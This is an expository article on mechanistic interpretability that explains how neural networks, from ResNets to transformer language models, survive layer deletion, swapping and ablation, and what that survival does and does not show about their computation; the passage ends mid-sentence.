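# Robustness to internal interventions as evidence about what a neural network computes

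## What is an internal intervention, and how can surviving one be evidence?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the program does its task well. Anyone who has the weights can run the network and inspect every intermediate value (the activations), but these values alone rarely explain how the network gets from input to output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that computation, and one of their main tools is the internal intervention, a change to a trained network's activations, weights or order of operations while it runs, with no retraining afterwards. They run the changed network on some inputs and compare the results with those of the original.

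Many large language models can lose a whole layer, or run two layers in the wrong order, and still predict text nearly as well as before. A model survives an intervention like this if its performance stays close to the original on a stated measure and a stated set of inputs. Survival bears on a disagreement about how these models work. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the view that every layer makes a small correction to a running prediction, with much overlap between layers, with the view that particular components have separate, specialised jobs. Whether survival favours the overlap view, as it first seems to, depends on what each view predicts about the intervention, and working that out takes some knowledge of how the model works internally.

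### A forward pass through a transformer

Transformers are the networks behind today's large language models. A transformer takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. One calculation from input to output is called a forward pass.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of transformers that most later work uses. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At each token's position, this vector is the starting value of a running sum called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that sum. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 such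 layers.

In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, lightly simplified, layer l does this:

z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here z(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention part, and m(l) is the output of the MLP. After the last layer, the network rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

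Since each layer only adds to the stream, the final state is the starting vector plus every a(l) and every m(l). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) uses this to rewrite the forward pass so that each component contributes directly to the logits. But each layer also takes the sum so far as its input, so an early change can alter everything that later layers add. McGrath and colleagues therefore distinguish direct effects from total effects. The direct effect of altering a component is the change in the output when every other component keeps its value from the original run. The total effect is the change in the output when later components can change too. Suppose a researcher removes a head that adds 2 to the logit for "Rome". The direct effect is −2. If later layers then add 1.4 more to "Rome" (self-repair), the total effect is only −0.6. Ablation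 experiments normally measure the total effect.

### What researchers change

The crudest intervention is to delete a layer. The network skips layer l, so z(l) equals z(l−1) and the next layer receives the stream unchanged. In a swap, the network runs layer l+1 before layer l. In a repeat, it runs the same layer two or more times, feeding the stream from each run into the next. None of these interventions changes the weights.

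Other interventions overwrite the output of something smaller, such as a head, an MLP or a few neurons. An intervention that removes a component's contribution, by deleting it or overwriting its output, is an ablation. The researcher has to write some value in the component's place, because, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no built-in null value for a component's output. If A(X) is the component's output on input X, the usual choices are these:

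- zero ablation writes 0;
- mean ablation writes the average of A(X) over many inputs;
- resample ablation writes A(X′), the output on another input X′.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component's value with a constant optimised to harm the model's performance as little as possible. It also notes that if only one prompt in the dataset is long enough to reach a given token position, the mean there is just that prompt's own value, so mean ablation leaves it unchanged.

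Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe resampling with a pair of prompts. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP. The researcher then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that MLP's output with the saved one, and measures the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". Both prompts are in English and state the location of a landmark, so the replacement keeps that information and changes only which landmark is in question. Zeroing the MLP's output would remove all of this information. The result can depend on the replacement value. When *Through the Looking Glass* replaced everything outside a proposed circuit (a subset of components put forward as the mechanism behind one behaviour), 33 percent of predictions survived zeros and 3 percent survived resampled values.

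An internal intervention can also edit the weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) sets parts of a model's weight matrices to zero, and finds that replacing them with the matrix's average weight does nearly the same damage. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) explains that overwriting an activation changes one run of the computation, while editing a weight changes the parameters used in every run. The paper constructs cases in which overwriting any single carrier of the relevant information flips the network's decision, but no single weight ablation does. Whether a component looks dispensable or decisive may therefore depend on which kind of intervention is used.

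### Why retraining would spoil the inference

Engineers who shrink networks often remove parts and then train the rest until performance recovers. This is sensible for their purpose, but it is nearly useless for learning what the original network computed, because the retrained network may perform the task in a new way.

*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) shows that a network can recover a concept after the neurons encoding it are removed. The researchers ranked the neurons of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to pick out names in text, by how strongly they encoded location names, and set the weights of the top half to zero. The F1 score, which combines the share of names found with the share of findings that were right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it was back at 0.915. The removed concept, which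 had been mainly in later layers, now appeared in earlier ones. In another small model, DistilGPT2, they removed the same number of neurons at random, and retraining raised the score from 0.219 to 0.453, slightly above the original 0.443. Someone who compared only the original and retrained scores would conclude that half the neurons did nothing, even though the score fell when they were removed.

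The ban on retraining can make failures misleading. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song comes back. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits downstream. An intervention on a network without retraining is always sudden in this way, so failure can exaggerate what the altered part was doing, while survival is less prone to this error.

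### How to measure survival

Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which the altered and original networks rank the same next token first. Lad and colleagues deleted or swapped layers and report that the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions. Agreement ignores everything ranked below first place, whereas the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions. For original probabilities p and altered probabilities q, it is the sum over tokens of p · log(p/q), and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

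Loss measures how well the network predicts the actual text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, averaged over many positions. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) used perplexity in an early layer-deletion test on a transformer. Benchmark accuracy is a coarser measure, the share of questions in a standard set that the network answers correctly.

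These measures can disagree about a single prediction. Suppose the original network gives one token a probability of 0.90 and another 0.10, and the altered network gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The top token is the same, so agreement is perfect, but the KL divergence is about 0.29 (with natural logarithms), which is not small. If the less likely token is the one that came next, the loss improves from 2.30 to 0.80. For questions with one right and one wrong answer, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the difference between the two answers' logits, because a component that raises both equally doesn't change it.

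Whatever the measure, the score is an average. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes it as the expected value of a score Y(X, I), with the input X drawn from one stated distribution and the intervention I from another. Changing either distribution changes the claim. For example, a network that survives when a tenth of its units get foreign values may well fail when half of them do. The number of trials also matters, because the average is estimated from a sample. For a score between 0 and 1, a bound that Asiaee uses implies that 738 independent trials are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05 at 95 percent confidence, and a margin of 0.01 takes more than 18,000. Many papers leave such choices unstated. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution among the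 choices that can change the outcome.

A control helps researchers decide what counts as "close to the original". Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, zero a proposed circuit, then zero a random set with the same number and types of components, and compare the accuracies. Removing any components lowers performance somewhat, and zeroing the random set gives an estimate of how much.

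### From survival to a hypothesis

Survival supports one hypothesis over another only if the first makes survival more probable than the second does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* calls this the General Law of Likelihood, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence. So even if a hypothesis makes survival very probable, survival gives it almost no support over a rival that makes survival nearly as probable.

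Suppose a researcher deletes one part of a network and has three hypotheses about it, all equally probable before the deletion. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Hypothesis about the part | Probability before | Probability of survival if true | Probability after survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Used but backed up | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Used with no backup | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

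Each entry in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of the three products, 0.60. Survival nearly rules out sole dependence, since "unused" is now 19 times as probable as "used with no backup". But it favours "unused" over "used but backed up" by a factor of only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and a researcher who favoured backup before the experiment should still favour it afterwards. Separating those two as firmly as a single result excludes sole dependence would take about seventeen independent results of this kind. Deleting the same part again on similar prompts does not give independent results, because a backup that worked once will probably work again.

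If the network had failed, the three probabilities would have been 0.04, 0.17 and 0.79. So in this example, failure would have favored one hypothesis, while survival leaves two plausible.

The middle column depends on the test as well as the network. If the measure is so coarse that the network would pass 60 percent of the time even after losing something irreplaceable, the probabilities after survival become 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26, and the experiment has shown very little. A stricter measure can make survival more informative. If the backup is imperfect and would meet the stricter standard only 40 percent of the time, the probabilities after survival are 0.68 for "unused" and 0.29 for "used but backed up".

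### Four conclusions that survival can suggest

Researchers draw at least four different conclusions from survival, and each needs its own kind of intervention.

The most modest claim is that the part is unnecessary, meaning that the network can do without it on the inputs tested. If the network still performs well after the part is deleted, that supports the claim almost by definition. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that such results hold only for the prompts in the experiment. A network may also use a part it can do without, and McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding from a weak ablation effect that a component is unimportant.

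A second possible conclusion is that the part is duplicated. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a toy circuit in which component C is active if A or B is active. Overwriting only A or only B with its value from a corrupted prompt doesn't change the output, so each looks idle. But in a run on the corrupted prompt, putting back either one's value from the original prompt restores the output, which shows that both can do the job. Removing both together would also reveal their role. Survival of A's removal alone cannot establish duplication, because the output would also survive if A had no job at all.

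Swapping two neighbouring layers tests whether their order matters. If the layers compute f and g and add the results to the stream z, the normal order gives z + f(z) + g(z + f(z)), and the swapped order gives z + g(z) + f(z + g(z)). These are nearly equal if each layer adds nearly the same thing whether or not the other has already run. Lad and colleagues found that swapping adjacent middle layers did less harm than deleting one, and took this as a sign that some of the operations commute, though they call for more experiments. Both layers still run after a swap, so the result doesn't show whether either is needed.

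The last conclusion is that the specific content of a part's output does not matter, even if its presence does. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found an example in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model answering two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's margin, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong letters, by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Overwriting the selected neurons with their values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were almost constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12 between questions. The model relied on a steady signal that carried no detectable information about the particular capital. A 27 percent cut does not reverse a preference, so counting right answers could easily have missed even the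 effect of zeroing. In a second task, which required two facts in sequence, the content did matter for one group of neurons, where substituting values from another question did about as much damage as zeroing.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen inputs and keep what is constant. Surviving resampling therefore doesn't show that the network can do without a component, because a component that supplies the same indispensable value every time will pass.

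Three problems can undermine any of these readings. Redundancy means that more than one component can do the same job, so a network can survive the loss of a part it was using. An insensitive test can miss a real loss because its measure is too coarse or its inputs never require the part. Activation shift means that internal activations move outside the range they take on ordinary inputs, which can make the altered run a poor guide to what the network normally does.

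## Why can a residual network lose a layer and still work?

The residual stream in transformers comes from image classifiers, and researchers deleted layers from those classifiers before anyone tried it on large language models. A residual network, or ResNet, is a stack of blocks that each turn an input y into y + f(y). In older image networks such as VGG, each layer passes only f(y) to the next.

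### The 2016 lesion study

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a 54-block ResNet and a 15-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. (The ResNet counts as 110 layers deep because each block contains two convolutional layers.) They then removed one block or layer at a time, without retraining, and measured the classification error. Every VGG layer had 128 channels, so they could remove any one without creating a mismatch in channel count between its neighbours.

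Deleting any single layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, but deleting a block of the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the few downsampling blocks, which shrink the image representation between stages of the network, and even deleting one of those did only modest damage. A ResNet with 66 blocks gave similar results on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, though its downsampling blocks mattered more. None of these networks had been trained with blocks missing, and when Veit and colleagues trained one with random blocks switched off, it became only slightly more resilient.

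They also deleted several blocks at once. Error rose smoothly as they deleted more, from about 6 percent in the intact CIFAR-10 network to around 20 percent after ten deletions, and performance had dropped severely by twenty deletions. They then swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks of compatible size, leaving the downsampling blocks in place. Error again rose gradually as the order moved further from the original.

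Not every network with skip connections is this tolerant. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) removed random blocks from later vision models, and the accuracy of ViT-B, a vision transformer, was close to zero once a third of its blocks were removed. The same study left ResNet out of the comparison because it was "much more fragile". This conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems to, since twenty blocks out of 54 is also more than a third.

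### One network as 2^n paths

Veit and colleagues explained their results by writing the network out as a sum. For three blocks with input y_0:

y_1 = y_0 + f_1(y_0)

y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_1)

y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_1) + f_3(y_2)

The input reaches f_2 by two routes, because y_1 contains both y_0 and f_1(y_0), and it reaches f_3 by four. At each block the signal can go through f or around it, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output, and n blocks give 2^n. Deleting block 2 removes every path through f_2 and leaves four: the one that skips everything, the one through f_1, the one through f_3, and the one through f_1 and then f_3. Exactly half of the paths go through any given block's f, so deleting one block leaves 2^(n−1) paths. VGG has only one path through its layers, so deleting any layer breaks it.

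The surviving half includes most of the short paths, because a path that goes through x of the n blocks has an x/n chance of using the deleted one. In the 54-block network, one deletion removes 1 in 54 of the single-block paths but half of the 27-block paths. Veit and colleagues argued that the short paths are the ones that matter. They measured how much of the training gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights) travels along paths of each length, and nearly all of it came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks. Those paths make up only 0.45 percent of the total, while more than 95 percent of paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, to keep the paths short, and its error was 5.96 percent, compared with 6.10 percent for the full network.

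Later work on training supports this. *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (2025) approximates the gradient in repeated passes, and four passes are enough to match exact training on a 54-block ResNet. With no passes, when each block receives only the gradient that comes back along the skip connections, accuracy on CIFAR-10 still reaches about 85 percent. These results are about how the network learns, though, and a short route for the gradient does not establish what the trained network computes.

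### Do many paths make an ensemble?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models, usually trained separately, whose predictions are averaged. Losing one model does little harm because each of the others can do the whole task. Veit and colleagues concluded that the paths of a ResNet behave like an ensemble, because performance declined smoothly as the number of intact paths fell, as it does in ensembles. They added that ResNets are not strict ensembles.

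The step from paths to ensemble is the weak part of the argument. The expansion holds for any functions f_1, f_2 and f_3, including those of an untrained network, so the number of paths cannot by itself explain why a particular network survives. An older paper, *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), studied highway networks, close relatives of ResNets in which learned gates set how much of its input each layer copies and how much it replaces. Two of these networks had 50 layers each and the same kind of skip connection, and so the same number of paths. The experiment forced one layer at a time to copy its whole input. This had little effect when applied to layers 15 to 45 of the network for handwritten digits, but it damaged performance when applied to any of the first 40 or so layers of the network for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of photograph.

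The paths are not separate models either. Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, object that the blocks are nonlinear, so f_2(u + v) does not generally equal f_2(u) + f_2(v). Suppose f_2 returns the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't, and y_0 and f_1(y_0) both equal 1. Then f_2 receives their sum, 2, and returns 1. It would return 0 if given either part alone, so its output belongs to neither path. Wu and colleagues therefore count one sub-network for each block plus one for the bare input, and this number grows linearly with depth rather than exponentially.

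Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, defend the ensemble view but call the analogy "not exact", because the paths share parameters. A block that goes missing goes missing from half of the supposed members at once. Their own version multiplies each block's output by a factor λ and expands the network in powers of it:

output = z + λ Σ F_i(z) + λ² Σ F′_j(z) F_i(z) + higher powers

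The first sum has one term for each block. The second has one for each pair with i before j, where F′_j is the derivative of block j. Deleting a block removes 1/n of the terms in the first sum and 2/n of those in the second. If λ is small, the first sum dominates and the 54-block network loses about 1/54 of what its blocks add, which fits the mild damage far better than "half of the paths" does. But this loss is small because the updates are small. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) offers theoretical support for a different kind of ensemble, one that changes during training, and uses it to explain why ResNets are easy to train, not why they survive deletion.

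### Small refinements to a shared estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) propose the main rival explanation in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. They suggest that all the blocks in a stage work on the same set of features. The first block produces a rough version, and later blocks improve it. If one is missing, the next receives a slightly worse estimate of the same features and can still function mostly as before. Neighbouring blocks are partly interchangeable for the same reason, though Greff and colleagues allow that a network could come to depend on a particular order.

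Greff and colleagues tested whether blocks refine an estimate by comparing each block's value for a feature with the value the feature was converging to, using 5,000 images and a 50-layer ResNet. If blocks do refine an estimate, the difference should average zero. It did in the first three stages, and its spread shrank from block to block, but in the fourth stage the values were too low on average. These results are fairly weak support for refinement. Greff and colleagues note that batch normalization, a standard component that recentres activations, makes a zero average likely. The spread could also shrink without refinement, because even a random walk gets closer to its endpoint as fewer steps remain.

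Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a sharper meaning. If h is the state before a block and F(h) is the block's output, the loss after the block is approximately

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∇L(h)

so a small update lowers the loss when it points against the gradient ∇L. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two and found it negative for every block, most clearly for the later ones. In the last block of a 54-block ResNet it was only about −0.1, so most of that block's output pointed elsewhere.

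If the last block performs a refinement step, running it again should refine the representation further. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran it 20 extra times. The activations exploded, so they scaled down the block's output. Accuracy on borderline test images then rose from 43 to 53 percent, but the loss on the whole test set got worse. Training a network whose later blocks share weights also worked poorly without adjustments to the normalization. The blocks may each refine the representation, but they are not simply copies of one step.

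Much of this evidence would also fit an ensemble. In boosting, a way of building ensembles, each new member corrects the errors of the sum so far, so it also points against the gradient. Jastrzębski and colleagues, who note this resemblance, also found that accuracy rises gradually when the classifier reads the state after each successive block. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports a similar gradual convergence in language models. The running total of an ensemble's votes would converge gradually too.

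### What small updates predict by themselves

Both readings assume that each block changes the state only a little, so we should work out how much of the robustness follows from that assumption alone.

Take two neighbouring blocks, a and then b, with input x. Write f_a and f_b for their outputs at x, and J_a and J_b for their Jacobians, the matrices that give the change in each output for a small change in input. In the normal order the result is

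x + f_a(x) + f_b(x + f_a(x)) ≈ x + f_a + f_b + J_b f_a

The last term is the part of b's work that depends on a having already run. The errors follow by subtraction:

- deleting a leaves x + f_b, which loses f_a + J_b f_a;
- swapping the two gives x + f_a + f_b + J_a f_b, which leaves an error of J_a f_b − J_b f_a;
- running both on x in parallel and adding the results gives x + f_a + f_b, which loses J_b f_a.

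If the blocks' outputs and Jacobians are all of small size ε, deleting a block changes the network's output by about ε, while swapping two blocks or running them in parallel changes it by about ε². For example, let x = (1, 1). Block a adds 0.1 times the second coordinate to the first, and block b adds 0.1 times the first coordinate to the second.

| Run | Result | Distance from normal |
|---|---|---|
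| a, then b | (1.10, 1.11) | 0 |
| b, then a | (1.11, 1.10) | 0.014 |
| a and b in parallel | (1.10, 1.10) | 0.010 |
| b only | (1.00, 1.10) | 0.100 |

The swap does about a seventh of the damage of the deletion. Yet each block writes to a coordinate that the other never touches, so neither could replace the other. They are not voting on a common answer or refining a common estimate. With 1 in place of 0.1, the damage from either the swap or the deletion would be 1.41, so the small size of the updates is what protects the network.

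Measurements on real networks fit this account. In *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View*, Chang, Meng and colleagues (2017) derived a similar deletion error and then measured the blocks of a 54-block ResNet. Most blocks' outputs were much smaller than their inputs. The exceptions were the first blocks of the stages, where the downsampling happens and where Veit and colleagues had seen the most damage. Across ResNets of different depths, the average output size was roughly inversely proportional to the number of blocks. The account also predicts that deleting a block with a large output will do serious damage. Jastrzębski and colleagues built a ten-block ResNet with no downsampling, in which the first block's output was up to twice the size of its input, and deleting that block was catastrophic.

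The results of shuffling layers also fit Dherin and Munn's expansion, in which the leading effect of a new order is a sum of errors, one of the form J_a f_b − J_b f_a for each pair of blocks whose relative order has changed. Veit and colleagues plotted their shuffling results against Kendall's tau, a statistic based on the number of those pairs. A growing sum of small terms would produce the smooth rise in error they found, so the rise can be explained without treating the network as an ensemble.

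Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, applied the parallel case to the attention part and the MLP of a transformer layer, which normally run one after the other, and derived the same errors. They scored each layer by how much the MLP's output changed when its input lacked the attention part's contribution. This score is in effect the size of J_b f_a relative to f_b. In GPT-2-large, running the two parts in parallel raised the loss by 0.02 when done in 18 low-scoring layers, and by 0.29 when done in just four high-scoring layers.

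A small change to the state can still cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose the toy network answers "yes" when the first coordinate exceeds 1.05. Swapping the blocks preserves the answer, but deleting block a reverses it. To keep working after losing a layer, a network therefore also needs most inputs to lie far from a decision boundary, as they seem to for CIFAR-10. Jastrzębski and colleagues counted an image as borderline if a change of less than 10 percent in probability would flip its predicted class, and they found about 51 such images in the test set.

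Small updates and comfortable margins therefore predict much of what Veit and colleagues saw, whether the blocks vote, refine or do unrelated jobs. In all three cases the network would probably still work after losing a layer, so the fact that it does is only weak evidence for one over another.

### Observations that could separate the two readings

Deleting a block is more informative when researchers also track how the effect changes through the later blocks. Suppose there are 20 blocks, each of which removes a tenth of the remaining distance to a target that starts 1 unit away. The first block moves the state by 0.1. Without it, every later block starts further from the target and so moves the state more, and the final distance is 0.135 instead of 0.122. The initial loss of 0.1 shrinks to under 0.014. If the blocks instead added fixed votes to a total, the final loss would still be 0.1.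 In the derivation, this kind of refinement makes J_b f_a point against f_a, while for independent votes it is close to zero.

When the damage from removing a block shrinks, the network might simply be dampening any disturbance, so the experiment needs a control. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* compared block ablations in a hybrid vision model with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the block had computed. How the rest of the network compensated depended on the content of the missing block, and the size of the disturbance did not explain it. This is hard to reconcile with blocks casting fixed votes, and small updates alone would not predict it.

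The directions of successive updates offer another way to tell averaging from refinement. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, compare averaging with a strict form of refinement in which the layers move the hidden state along a smooth curve in small steps. Neighbouring updates on such a curve point in similar directions. Under averaging, each layer makes its own noisy attempt at the whole transformation, so neighbouring updates should be nearly perpendicular.

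Averaging and following a smooth curve also differ in how the loss should fall as depth ℓ grows. Averaging ℓ independent errors leaves a typical error of about 1/√ℓ, and since the loss near its minimum grows with the square of the error, the loss falls as 1/ℓ. For a smooth curve, each step errs by about 1/ℓ², the independent errors add up to about 1/ℓ^1.5, and the loss falls as 1/ℓ³. Liu and colleagues reproduced both patterns in small networks trained to imitate a deeper one. The evidence from language models favours averaging, because neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated and about 200 published training results gave an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the 1 that averaging predicts.

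An exponent near 1 does not by itself rule out smooth refinement, which also gave one in the small networks when training was incomplete. Liu and colleagues accept that groups of layers may still have different jobs. The result is also weak evidence against refinement as Greff and colleagues describe it, in which blocks make noisy corrections to a running estimate. If the noise is independent from block to block, those updates would be nearly perpendicular too.

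## What happens when a language model's layers are deleted, reordered or repeated?

Researchers have also run the ResNet lesion tests on language models, and again most layers can be removed one at a time with little damage. This result is expected when each layer makes only a small update, whatever the layers compute. The locations of the fragile layers and the relative damage from different rearrangements are more informative, because rival accounts of the middle layers differ on them.

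### Deleting or swapping one layer

The Tuned Lens paper proposed replacing a layer's output with its mean. Lad and colleagues used zeros instead, which amounts to skipping the layer, so that each deletion would have a matching swap. To swap layers 3 and 4, they ran 1-2-4-3-5, and the matching deletion was 1-2-4-5. These two runs differ only in whether layer 3 runs after layer 4 or is skipped.

The study covered 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but its main deletion and swap results come from four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32. The experiments ran each altered model on one million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm, as measured by either KL divergence or top-token agreement, and accuracy on three benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

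The best-known result, given in the paper's abstract, is that the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their top predictions. The paper never specifies which layers this range covers. It can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping that layer was catastrophic in every model, and it probably describes only the layers away from the ends. The paper plots agreement with the intact model, so reproducing one of that model's mistakes counts as a success. At 72 percent, more than a quarter of the top predictions have changed, which is a serious loss for a model that has to write a long answer one token at a time.

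Without its first layer, a model spread its probability over many tokens, giving high-entropy predictions. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors. They describe it as a function of the current token alone, which is too strong because the first layer also has attention heads. They also suggest that deleting it gives the later layers inputs unlike those they were trained on (activation shift). If that is right, the collapse exaggerates the first layer's contribution, because the later layers are failing on unfamiliar inputs as well as on missing information. Swapping the last two layers caused a similar collapse in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

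Some of GPT-2's robustness may come from its training. OpenAI trained it with dropout, which sets random activations to zero at each training step and so discourages reliance on any one of them. Lad and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL with Pythia 1.4B, which is about the same size, and found smoother trends across the layers of GPT-2. In the second half of GPT-2, the attention outputs of neighbouring layers became increasingly similar, while in Pythia they were nearly perpendicular. Dropout could explain this, but so could depth, since GPT-2 XL has 48 layers to Pythia's 24, and more layers allow smaller steps and more overlap. Veit and colleagues found that training a ResNet with whole blocks switched off made it only slightly more resilient, which is weak evidence against dropout being the main cause. Separating the two causes would require models that differ only in dropout.

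Lad and colleagues also compared what each component wrote to the residual stream before and after swapping neighbouring layers. In both models, the direction of the output stayed much the same. This is better evidence that neighbouring layers commute than the fact that the model still works after a swap, because it directly checks whether the swap changes what the layers write.

### Four proposed stages

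Lad and colleagues hypothesized from the pattern of fragile and robust layers that language models process text in four stages. Most of the evidence for the individual stages comes from other methods.

| Proposed stage | Evidence from altering layers | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization: early layers join tokens into words and names | Collapse when the first layer is deleted or moved | Early attention heads favour nearby tokens |
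| Feature engineering: the model works out what the words mean in context | Little harm from deletions and swaps; some moved MLPs imitate the layer they displace | Probes for word meaning do best in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling: many components vote for possible next tokens | Little harm from deletions and swaps | Logit lens; counts of prediction neurons |
| Residual sharpening: the last layers remove unlikely candidates | Some models collapse when the last two layers are swapped; repeating late layers lowers entropy | Counts of suppression neurons; larger MLP outputs |

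On their own, layer deletion and swapping experiments distinguish only a fragile start, a robust middle and, in some models, a fragile end. The boundary between the second and third stages falls inside the robust middle, so these experiments can't locate it.

The attention measurements support detokenization more directly than the collapse does, because the collapse would follow from any account in which later layers depend on the first layer's output. Lad and colleagues measured how much of each layer's attention goes to the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens, and found it highest in the early layers. In Pythia 2.8B they also found a head in layer 2 that carries information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, object that later layers may attend less to the last few tokens either because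 they attend to tokens further back or because they spread their attention over more tokens.

As evidence for feature engineering, Lad and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to decide whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers but stayed below about 65 percent on a question with two possible answers. A probe can also find information that the model never uses. The swaps provide evidence beyond the model's survival. When an MLP in this region ran one place early, its output resembled that of the layer it had displaced more than its own usual output. We should expect this if a layer's contribution depends on what is still missing from the stream, as refinement implies. However, the result comes from only two models and was clearer in Pythia than in GPT-2.

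The evidence for the third stage comes mainly from the logit lens, which takes the residual stream after an earlier layer and converts it to token probabilities using the model's final step. Up to about the middle of the network, these predictions have high entropy. After that, they become steadily more definite and closer to the final output. The model may be computing its choice of token at this point, or the answer may have been present earlier in a form that the final step can't decode.

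Lad and colleagues also counted neurons whose output weights strongly raise the logits of a few tokens. These prediction neurons appear around the model's midpoint and are most common at about 85 percent of its depth. To test whether prediction neurons work as an ensemble, the researchers trained probes on neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that read several prediction neurons beat probes that read one, and sometimes beat the model itself. This shows that information about the ending is spread over many neurons, but not that the model adds it up as the probe does. A trained probe would also usually improve with more inputs.

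Lad and colleagues take the robustness of this region as a sign of redundancy or self-repair. When they swapped layers, the MLPs here kept writing their usual outputs, which were nearly perpendicular to their neighbours'. They interpret this as a high degree of specialisation, which complicates that explanation and seems at odds with the name "ensembling". But the averaging that Liu and colleagues describe would also produce nearly perpendicular outputs, so the angles don't show whether these MLPs share a function.

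For the last stage, Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice, in the pattern 5-5-6-6-7-7. When the block was in the second half of the model, the final prediction had lower entropy than the intact model's. Repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent of the depth also improved benchmark scores. Suppression neurons, which lower the logits of particular tokens, are most common near the end, so running those layers twice may increase suppression. In their June 2025 revision, they called this stage "residual sharpening" and offered the four stages as a framework. In the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they renamed it "residual calibration" and called the whole proposal a hypothesis. Calibrating a prediction can mean making it less confident as well as more, so the new name is a weaker claim.

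### Rearranging many layers at once

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett et al., 2024) compares a model's layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, each adding a few strokes. If the middle layers all read and write the residual stream in the same format, changing their order should not ruin the model's output. Sun and colleagues tested this by altering anything from one middle layer to nearly the whole network, mainly in Llama2-7B, a 32-layer language model, and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that fills in missing words.

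Sun and colleagues did no training in their main Llama2 experiments. They scored the model on five benchmarks and scaled the results so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the performance of the intact model. The usual evaluation of BERT includes training after the layers are rearranged, so those scores are not evidence about the original computation. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which they froze BERT's own weights and trained only an added output layer.

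They replaced the normal run through the middle layers with one of six alternatives:
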